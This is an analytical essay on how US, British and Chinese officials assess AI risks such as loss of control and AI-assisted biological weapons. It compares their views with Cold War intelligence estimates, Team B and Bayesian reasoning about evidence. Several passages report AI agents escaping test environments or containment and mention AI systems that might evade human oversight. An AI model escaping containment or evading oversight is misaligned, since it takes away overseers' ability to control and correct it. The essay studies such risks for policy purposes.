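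British agencies have made firmer claims. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, which on Britain's scale means a probability of at least 95 percent. Those two years have passed, so the forecast can be checked, though it would be hard to separate AI's share of any increase from other causes. British agencies have been more tentative about loss of control. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2025 that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that his service had to think now about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He did not say how likely he thought this was.

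China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is blunter than any of these. The committee warned that AI could enable people without expertise to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. But the committee was writing guidance for industry, and it risked little by listing possible dangers. The framework gives no probabilities and does not show how seriously Chinese intelligence officers take either danger.

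### A survey of 111 practitioners

The people behind an agreed assessment disagree more than it shows. A survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives some idea of how much. They sent 350 invitations, first through professional contacts and then through people those contacts suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people replied, all based in the United States. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the American government, and about a fifth of that group had served in an intelligence agency.

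The researchers asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered toward the two ends.

The two officials' odds differ by a factor of 17, since a probability of 15 percent means odds of 3 to 17 and 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. As section 5 showed, a report that both officials read the same way would leave that ratio unchanged, so it would take a good deal of evidence to bring their estimates together.

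Some of the spread probably comes from the question's wording, since respondents who expected the same future could give very different numbers depending on how they read "outside human control." The phrase could describe a software agent that escapes its test environment for an afternoon, or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Other answers suggest that many respondents meant something closer to the agent. While 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050. Most put the risk of human extinction below 1 percent.

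The sample leans toward people who already take AI seriously. More than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey had the support of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject. The researchers warn that people who see AI as an important issue may be over-represented. At most 97 respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If the 239 people who did not reply would all have given lower figures, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 percent instead of 87. Their views are unknown and may well resemble those of the people who answered. The survey is therefore better evidence that opinion is divided than that the typical American official puts the risk at one in three.

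The survey received its last answers six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it shows what respondents thought before the summer's most alarming incidents became public.

Respondents also disagreed about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent said less than 1 percent, 12 percent said 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to name a figure. Two officials who agree about the size of the risk could therefore still recommend opposite policies.

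### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two sides apparently had different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seemed to regard the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as they had once regarded climate talks. The Americans, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialized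 channel for managing risk.

No further official round took place for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report that May, said alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

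President Trump visited Beijing that month and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then said the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers. In July, news reports put the first session in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the talks for the United States. This put an official responsible for trade and finance in charge of a subject that the National Security Council and the State Department had handled two years before.

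The incident channel came out of the Washington summit in late September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue that would next meet by November. It also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The word had usually meant a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, so using it for all AI makes an "SI incident" hard to picture. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the statement gave few details. The two sides also agreed to sign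 a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

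Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm mood but unresolved disputes over chips. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The account of the new agreement comes from Bessent, who was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements.

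The two governments quickly set up a way to talk about accidents, within six months of deciding to do so, but in that time they did not agree on any limit to what either country's developers may build.

### Why they differ over loss of control

The two governments' stated positions are similar. ODNI's analysts and Xi both want humans to stay in control, and by Bessent's account Trump accepted that principle for military decisions. But "human control" can mean that an officer approves each strike, that a government can give orders to developers, or that a system cannot act outside its instructions. The Shenzhen agreement concerns the first meaning. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment with no officer involved, so a rule about military decisions would not have stopped them. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include all three meanings, as well as the Communist Party's control over what chatbots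 may write. The governments still disagree about whether the danger justifies common limits on AI. Xi has at least called for cooperation on such limits, while Trump has rejected them.

Of the five reasons for disagreement in section 5, a difference in evidence explains this case poorly. The summer's incidents were public and not all American. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a WIRED report from August that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, had also escaped containment. If a lack of shared evidence had kept the leaders apart, they should have moved closer between May and November, yet Trump opposed regulation in Shenzhen as he had in Washington. If private evidence explained the disagreement, the American side should be more worried, since American companies build the strongest unreleased models and American officials have better access to them. Yet it is the American president who plays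 down the danger. Evidence does help to explain the timing, if the officials quoted in May described their motives correctly, because two years of silence ended within weeks of the arrival of Mythos.

What each government has at stake explains more of the disagreement. Suppose two governments both see a 10 percent chance that unrestrained development will lead to a disaster in which each loses 100 units, and that common limits would prevent it. Without limits, each has an expected loss of 10 units. If the limits would make the leading country lose 20 units of advantage and the country behind it lose 2, the leader should refuse them and the follower should ask for them, even though both hold the same belief about the threat.

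Trump's stated reason for avoiding guardrails, preserving American leadership, fits this account almost exactly. Bessent gave a related reason after Shenzhen, when he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyber attacks. The account can also be tested. If Chinese models took a clear lead, Beijing's interest in limits should fall and Washington's should grow. There may already be a small sign of this. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to China's most capable models, and by then the gap with American models had become small.

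Different assumptions, rather than different stakes, can explain the spread of views among the American practitioners, who all serve or have served the same country. Twenty of them said AI would never pass from human-level ability to superintelligence, while the median respondent expected that to happen by 2038. Some argued that people can still manage systems that have no will of their own, while others ranked loss of control among the most serious and underrated risks. They also split over whether reliable warning signs would come before AI reaches human-level ability, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical, so they would draw different conclusions from a year without such signs.

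Assumptions about the rival also affect how governments interpret each other. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's request for talks to fear of losing the AI race. American analysts could explain a Chinese request in a similar way, since ODNI's assessment describes Chinese leaders as seeking to reduce tension when this gives them time to strengthen their position. If each side thinks the other would talk about safety whether or not it was worried about the risks, the likelihood ratio of such talk is close to 1, and neither learns much from it, even when a warning is sincere.

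The structure of the American intelligence system explains the omission of domestic AI accidents better than it explains the quarrel between the leaders. The agencies exist mainly to watch foreigners. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in California, its developer, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the police would all have a better claim to the case than an analyst of foreign threats. ODNI's analysts could readily cover China's ambitions, but it was not obvious that a domestic accident belonged in their work.

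Departmental interests have surely influenced the talks. Bessent discussed tariffs and farm purchases in the same November speech, and he has differed from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he has since played this down. But their disagreement is about what to sell to China, and it reveals little about how likely either man thinks loss of control is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that unless both governments have agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". Without comparable measurements, the two governments also cannot tell whether they disagree about the risks.

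### Why they differ over biological weapons

States argue less about AI and biological weapons, and the clearest gap is within the United States. Seventy-two percent of the practitioners ranked adversarial misuse of AI, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest threats to American security. ODNI's analysts did not mention AI when they wrote about biological weapons that spring. China's framework explicitly mentions the danger, but the outcomes announced in Washington and Shenzhen concerned incidents, testing and military decisions.

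Officials in both countries have little evidence to go on, and the same evidence is available to both. The best of it is the novice trial described in section 8, which an official who expects AI to arm amateurs and one who thinks the idea overblown can both cite in good faith. Suppose that making a weapon takes seven laboratory tasks in a row and that chatbots have the same effect on each. At the trial's central estimate, a factor of 1.4 per task, chatbots make the whole job about ten times as likely to succeed (1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5). At the low end of the trial's range, a factor of 0.74, they make it about an eighth as likely to succeed (0.74⁷ ≈ 0.12).

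Much then depends on whom an official imagines making the weapon. Suppose five state laboratories each have a 60 percent chance of producing a certain agent, and 10,000 amateurs who might try each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. On average, three laboratories and 0.1 amateurs succeed. Suppose AI then raises the laboratories' chance to 65 percent and multiplies the amateurs' chance by ten.

| Who might try | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
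|---|---|---|
| 5 state laboratories | 3 | 3.25 |
| 10,000 amateurs | 0.1 | 1 |

Someone focused on states sees the danger grow by about 8 percent, while someone focused on terrorists or lone attackers sees it grow tenfold. ODNI's pages on these weapons are almost entirely about states. They describe China, North Korea and Russia as probably already able to produce traditional pathogens and toxins. The help a chatbot gives a beginner hardly matters to programmes like these. China's committee and many of the practitioners were thinking about people without expertise. This difference in assumptions explains more of the American gap than any other factor, and it could exist even if everyone agreed on the laboratory results.

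The layout of the assessment may have contributed, because it puts AI under technology and biological agents under weapons, and a danger that combines them can be left out of both. In the 1940s, specialists on the Soviet bomb also worked separately from analysts of Soviet intentions, and few people could compare their conclusions. The practitioners' ranking is mostly the opinion of people who know AI better than pathogens. Only about 15 percent of the practitioners named chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a main field, while 55 percent named technology or technology policy.

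Washington and Beijing could disagree about how to keep AI from helping with biological weapons, even though an epidemic crosses borders and would harm both countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. A rule against publishing the weights of models that could help with biological weapons would hurt China's developers more than America's leading companies, which mostly keep their weights secret. In July Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries, as Quartz reports, while American officials considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open models. Beijing therefore has more to give up under such a rule, although Washington has more to give up under general limits on AI. If each government goes on favouring the restrictions that would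 hurt the other more, their differing stakes will explain this disagreement too, but neither has yet publicly proposed a specific rule about biology to the other.

ODNI's silence is weak evidence that its analysts are not worried. They wrote for the public and offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. Officials who feared that AI could help someone build a biological weapon might have good reason not to publicize the method.

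### What officials believe in private

Section 5 suggested looking for secret decisions or spending that contradict public statements. A few actions in 2026 do seem to conflict with what leaders say. Trump dismisses the danger but has agreed to an emergency channel for AI incidents. Xi champions open models while his officials discuss keeping the best ones at home. These contradictions don't show what either government believes. Trump might have accepted the channel because he is privately frightened, or he might think the risk is tiny and have accepted it as a small courtesy to a guest. Chinese officials might restrict their best models because they fear misuse, or because they want to stop rivals from copying them. Foreigners trying to interpret Moscow's missile defence spending in 1985 would have faced the same problem.

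The American record is partly visible because practitioners answered a confidential survey and some officials talk to reporters. No comparable survey of Chinese officials appears to exist. To estimate how likely Beijing's security services think a loss of control is, outsiders have to rely on speeches, guidance for industry and the opinions of scholars such as Xiao. These sources help show which dangers Chinese institutions have recognized, but not whether the people who command the armed forces would put the probability of losing control at 1 percent or 50 percent.

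The incident channel could eventually produce better evidence, because a government that reports an escape from one of its own laboratories admits a failure to its main rival and may reveal what its models can do. Officials who thought such escapes harmless would have little reason to report one. A warning about a domestic accident that the other side had not yet noticed would therefore be stronger evidence than any number of statements about human control. Whether a government ever gives such a warning depends partly on what counts as an incident, a question left open in September.

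## Institutional features that let a belief change

Washington and Beijing could use the channel they agreed on in September to share evidence that only one of them has. Governments have tried many ways of getting evidence to the people whose beliefs it should change, usually after an embarrassing mistake. A good method leads an agency to change its estimate when the evidence changes and to keep it otherwise. The second condition is easy to forget, and the most elaborate American experiment, in 1976, did not meet it.

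### Who collects and who judges

Independent collection means evidence gathered by a body with no budget or policy stake in the answer. It prevents the people who hold a belief from choosing the evidence. In 1962, photographs from U-2 aircraft overturned the judgment that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. In 1949, radioactive dust on an aircraft's filter disproved the forecast that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come in 1953. The US Air Force, which flew that aircraft, was not neutral about the Soviet Union, but the British and the US Navy took their own samples.

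Intelligence collection reveals a government's weapons more reliably than its intentions. Satellites provided good counts of Soviet launchers after 1961, yet American forecasts stayed too low for most of the decade. In October 1964, according to Garthoff, the agencies expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. The drafters had assumed that Moscow did not intend to match the American force, and they dropped this assumption only in 1969. Collection systems also take years to build. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellites 30 months before the first usable film came back, so a government has to fund collection before it knows which beliefs it will need to test.

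Separating estimators from the offices that stand to gain from their estimates worked well in a less famous case. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The American estimate of their size was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles ordered a special estimate, and CIA analysts pressed the Army, Navy and Air Force to justify their figures in detail, which the services often could not do. By 3 May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct".

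But the CIA had nothing to gain from a large Soviet missile force either, and that August it still expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They had four. An agency that buys no weapons can still acquire a stake in a judgment by publishing it, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Separation from the armed services also leaves an agency with less expertise. For most of the 1950s the CIA depended on the services for military figures, because they employed the people who understood armies and aircraft.

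### Recorded dissent and the weight of expertise

A dissent footnote keeps a minority judgment in front of readers until better evidence arrives. The Army and Navy had the most accurate figures for Soviet missiles in August 1960, and the State Department was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, but neither dissent changed the majority's judgment.

A dissenting footnote can also preserve a wrong answer. According to Garthoff, the Air Force argued in a February 1960 dissent that Moscow sought decisive superiority, and the dissent reappeared in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. The procedure did not require the Air Force to say when Moscow would achieve this superiority, or what evidence would persuade it that Moscow had other aims. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissents, which let an official pick the figure that supported the weapon he wanted.

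Giving more weight to technical specialists would have helped with Iraq's aluminum tubes, since the Department of Energy's analysts were the ones who had compared them with an Iraqi rocket. It would not have helped with the estimate of the Soviet bomb, because nuclear specialists were already making it and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking it. Specialists therefore need an outsider who can check their work, but each person who learns a secret makes it harder to keep.

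### The Team B experiment

A rival panel challenges an official estimate more strongly than a footnote does. A second group sees the same evidence, starts from different assumptions and writes its own estimate, so the official drafters have to defend theirs. The United States tried this in 1976 with its estimate of Soviet nuclear forces.

The proposal came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller. The board thought the estimates had been underrating Soviet weapons, which was true of the 1960s forecasts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board's chairman asked President Gerald Ford for a "competitive analysis" in August 1975, but William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put him off. Colby's successor,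 George Bush, agreed, and the two sides had settled the rules by June 1976. Board members took an active part in choosing the outsiders, who formed three panels. Two dealt with technical questions (missile accuracy and air defence) and the third with Soviet objectives.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the objectives panel, whose report is usually called Team B. In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel explains that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Nobody appointed a panel to make the opposite case. The members had twelve weeks, and their briefers included Major General Keegan, who believed the Soviets were building a beam weapon.

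The panel mainly accused the official drafters of mirror-imaging. American officials thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the panel argued that the drafters had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought so too. It believed Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. The charge had some merit. Garthoff agrees that American analysts underrated Soviet missiles and bombers aimed at Europe because they were preoccupied with weapons that could reach the United States.

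The panel then made the same mistake itself. To show that the Soviet Backfire bomber could threaten the United States, it pointed out that the Americans planned to refuel their own FB-111 bombers on the way to Soviet targets. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had practised little refuelling, but still thought it reasonable to suppose that the Backfire was meant for both European and intercontinental missions. It also expected the Soviets to build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but they built 235.

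According to the official estimate, the Soviets had little prospect of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel replied that the Soviets had been spending heavily since the 1960s on ways of detecting submarines without listening for them, such as by their wakes or magnetic effects. It wrote that, given this spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The obvious alternative explanation was that the research had not succeeded, and Garthoff reports that the threat never arose.

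The panel made a better point when it called the ten-year forecast far too firm for a subject that American scientists understood poorly. It asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the outcome. If the drafters had written "about 5 percent", they could have met the objection without suggesting that submarines would soon be easy to detect.

The dispute over accuracy had larger consequences. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the distance from the target within which half its warheads land. The smaller this distance, the more American missiles a Soviet strike could destroy in their underground silos. Before Team B, the agencies estimated this distance at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles, and after 1976 they generally used about 400. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found the Soviets' own figures, 650 to 700 metres, in the papers of the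 defence official Vitalii Kataev.

The square rule used for Blue Streak's silos shows the effect, if 700 metres is the true figure:

Estimate before Team B: (700 ÷ 470)² ≈ 2.2
Estimate after Team B: (700 ÷ 400)² ≈ 3.1

The old estimate had made the missiles look about twice as effective against silos as they were, and the new one about three times as effective. Analysts also overrated the improved missiles of the late 1970s. In 1981 the agencies judged that a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the American silos it targeted. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. By then the supposed weakness, known as the "window of vulnerability", had helped to justify a large American build-up.

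Podvig and Garthoff disagree about how much of this Team B caused. Podvig thinks the panel influenced the estimates, while Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small and that new evidence accounts for most of the later changes. Garthoff also concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong.

In 1978 the Senate committee found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the objectives panel's conclusions. It also criticized the agencies for sending junior analysts to debate famous outsiders, and noted that garbled accounts had leaked to the press. It thought much better of the technical panels, where it saw real give-and-take. Yet one of these was the panel on accuracy, a subject on which the estimate later moved away from the truth. The committee could not have known this, and it had declined to judge which side was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, defending Team B, objected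 that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true, a test that Team B fails.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan offered the best defence of a one-sided panel. He argued that its purpose was to explain past errors, and that a panel set up in 1962 would sensibly have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. But by 1962 everyone knew the direction of that error. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) describes an earlier panel of outsiders, the Gaither committee of 1957, which greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities. When an official proposed a similar group in 1966, a White House aide dismissed it as "another Gaither panel". People who commission a rival panel generally think they already know the direction of the mistake. Appointing two panels, instructed to argue opposite sides, would guard against this but cost twice as much.

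The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of judging each Soviet weapon in isolation. The official estimates did have both faults, but that did not make Team B's own assumptions correct.

### Scores, reviews and indicators

Agencies could also check their own past judgments by scoring forecasts that state a probability and looking for the reasons behind errors. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio 2026) describes early "validity studies" in which American agencies checked whether their assessments had proved accurate. The agencies abandoned these studies, but between 1972 and 1976 they set up offices to grade their reports, tried to express uncertainty more precisely, and, after failing to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, assigned analysts to argue against the prevailing view. Many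 of these reforms lapsed, and officials had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq.

One objection is that a good score may mean little if the judgments were easy. The CIA essay *On the Accuracy* argues that most judgments in past estimates were too easy to take pride in, and compares a tally of them to a major-league team's record against amateurs. Researchers can partly answer this objection by scoring forecasts against the usual frequency of such events, as Mandel and Barnes did, but events involving a new technology have no usual frequency.

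Reviewing a single famous error can lead analysts to overcorrect. American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles until 1961, underestimated them for most of the 1960s, and then, as Garthoff describes, became alarmed partly because they had underestimated them. In 1991 they discovered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and in 2002 they overestimated it. A long record of scored forecasts is less likely to have this effect, because it includes errors in both directions.

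Indicators fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a surprise. In 1959 a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests over a period of months but saw 15. Suppose a crash programme would have produced 25 tests on average and a slower one 12, with chance variation around each average. The probability of exactly 15 tests is about 1 percent for the crash programme and 7 percent for the slower one, a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of the slower one. The agencies gave up the belief in a crash programme. But nobody had said beforehand how many launch sites a search should find, so the 1960 photographs that showed none led to more than a year of argument.

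Indicators fail when analysts choose them for the wrong design. In 1949, for example, Americans took the lack of news about graphite as a sign that the Soviets were relying on heavy water. Indicators can also leak, as the missile estimates did, and a rival who knows what analysts are watching for can avoid doing it.

### Sharing evidence with another government

Shared evidence can bring allies' estimates together quickly, as it did for the British and American counts of Soviet medium-range missiles in 1962.

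But agreement between allies is much weaker evidence when both rely on the same source or assumption, such as the supposed shortage of Soviet uranium ore. Allies can also share reports without sharing the means to check them. The Americans had this problem with Curveball, a source whom another country's service was questioning. Sharing more usually increases the risk of exposing a source.

### How advice reaches a leader

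An accurate estimate is of little use if it never reaches the leader. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost tries to explain why some leaders miscalculate more than others. He studies the rules that govern whether officials can get information to the leader and whether agencies can see and challenge one another's information. By his count, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War.

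Jost calls institutions integrated when officials can both reach the leader and check what other agencies are telling him. In siloed institutions, officials can reach the leader but can't check what he hears from other agencies. Pakistan in the 1990s had a cabinet committee where diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers could advise the prime minister, but they had few ways to share information beforehand. In 1999 Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil heights in Kashmir, although its diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the move. Fragmented institutions keep the bureaucracy away from the leader's decisions. For much of Khrushchev's rule, neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had a seat on the main decision-making bodies. Jost argues that officials who can't influence decisions also stop looking for information.

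Jost tested the argument with data on institutions across many countries and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. He finds that integrated institutions tend to help leaders avoid miscalculation, contrary to the common view that bureaucracy only impairs their judgment. Leaders often reject such institutions anyway, because well-informed officials can turn the public against a leader or even overthrow him.

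If leaders adopt integrated institutions when they feel secure, some of their better judgment may come from being secure rather than from the institutions. Jost also studies decisions to start a crisis, which is a different task from judging a new weapon. His work is better evidence for the free exchange of information between agencies than for any particular remedy. The missile gap fits his siloed type until 1960, when the Air Force shared its data on suspected launch sites instead of only its conclusions.

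### The cases side by side

| Case | Features present | Contrary evidence | Changed estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Independent collection, sharing with Britain | Early 1944 (British conclusion) | November 1944 | Most of a year |
| Soviet bomb | Specialists, air sampling from 1949 | December 1946 (calcium orders) | September 1949 | Nearly 3 years |
| Soviet troop numbers | Estimators separate from the services | January 1960 (Khrushchev's figure) | May 1960 | About 4 months |
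| Missile gap | Dissent, outside panel, satellites from August 1960 | April 1960 (review of suspected sites) | September 1961 | 17 months |
| Soviet ICBM build-up | Satellites, dissent | Mid-1967 (nearly 700 launchers) | September 1969 | About 2 years |
| Soviet missile accuracy | Rival panel | None that supported the change | After 1976 | Moved away from the truth |
| Iraq's tubes | Dissent, specialists, inspectors from late 2002 | May 2001 (match with a rocket) | By March 2005, unpublished | Nearly 4 years |

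The delays are approximate, because each depends on which piece of evidence is counted as the start. The quickest correction came on a question that mattered little to policy, so the low stakes may explain its speed better than the CIA's independence does. Most of the cases also had several features at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

The larger problem is that most of these cases were chosen because they are famous failures. Suppose that 80 of 100 estimates allow recorded dissent and four of them fail, while four of the 20 without it also fail. Dissent is useful in this example, since it lowers the failure rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. But a historian who studies only the eight failures will find dissent in half of them and may conclude that it makes no difference. Readers can therefore use these seven cases to see how a feature breaks down, but not to estimate how often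 it works.

### What exists for AI

Several of these features already partly exist for AI. The British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, come closest to independent collection, although developers control their access to unreleased models. They are less clearly separate from interested parties, because CAISI's parent department also controls chip exports and AISI's parent department also promotes the technology industry.

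AISI's simulated networks have also served as indicators. The test on the hardest one gave a clear result, and the National Cyber Security Centre was ready to act on it. Loss of control has no equivalent test, but an agency could still write down now which events would raise its estimate of the risk, such as a developer going a week without being able to shut down its system.

Separate evaluators testing the same technology, as Irregular and the British institute do, are a better kind of rivalry than Team B, because they use different methods and nobody picked them for their conclusions. Scoring and dissent are harder to find. Nobody can score ODNI's public page on AI for accuracy, and readers can't tell from it whether any agency disagreed.

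The International AI Safety Report is the main document for sharing evidence between states. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work, and makes no policy recommendations. Officials in a country without a testing body can use it to learn which claims are well supported and where experts disagree. It doesn't cover what an unreleased model can do, who has stolen one or what a rival intends, because those facts are not in published research. It also goes out of date quickly and, like ODNI's March assessment, came out before the year's most alarming tests and incidents.

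The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel is to summarize the evidence every year without prescribing policy. It includes experts from many countries that build no leading models, which may make its findings easier for their governments to accept. But its mandate covers only non-military uses, and it has no power to inspect laboratories. It can narrow disagreements about the science, but not those that come from what each government stands to lose. The American-Chinese incident channel could supply evidence about laboratory accidents that neither body can get, if the governments use it.

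### When the new evidence is false

Most of these features are meant to make beliefs change sooner, and a rival could exploit this. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles, for example, influenced American estimates. An agency that reacts to every report is also vulnerable to ordinary errors, such as the mistaken AI-assisted report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

Bayes' rule allows for deception if analysts include it in the likelihood ratio. Suppose a source would report a weapons programme 90 percent of the time if one existed and 10 percent of the time if not, a ratio of 9. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the rival controls the source and would have it report a programme in either case, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

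Chance of the report if the programme exists: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93
Chance of the report if it does not: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37
Likelihood ratio: 0.93 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.5

The report should still raise the estimate at once, but by much less. As with Curveball, more reports from the same source would add almost nothing. If the rival would have to capture two sources separately, one report from each gives a combined factor of 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6.3. An agency worried about planted evidence should therefore look for a second source rather than wait for more reports from the first.

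For example, Khrushchev's claim about troop numbers led the CIA to check its own figure, even though he had a strong motive to mislead the Americans.

A government can also change its belief quickly without immediately acting on it or announcing it. Officials find it hard to take back a public warning about a threat, so an estimate that is still changing quickly is safer kept inside the government. In September 1949, Truman heard within a week of the first radioactive sample that a Soviet bomb was the leading explanation, but he did not tell the public until two weeks later.
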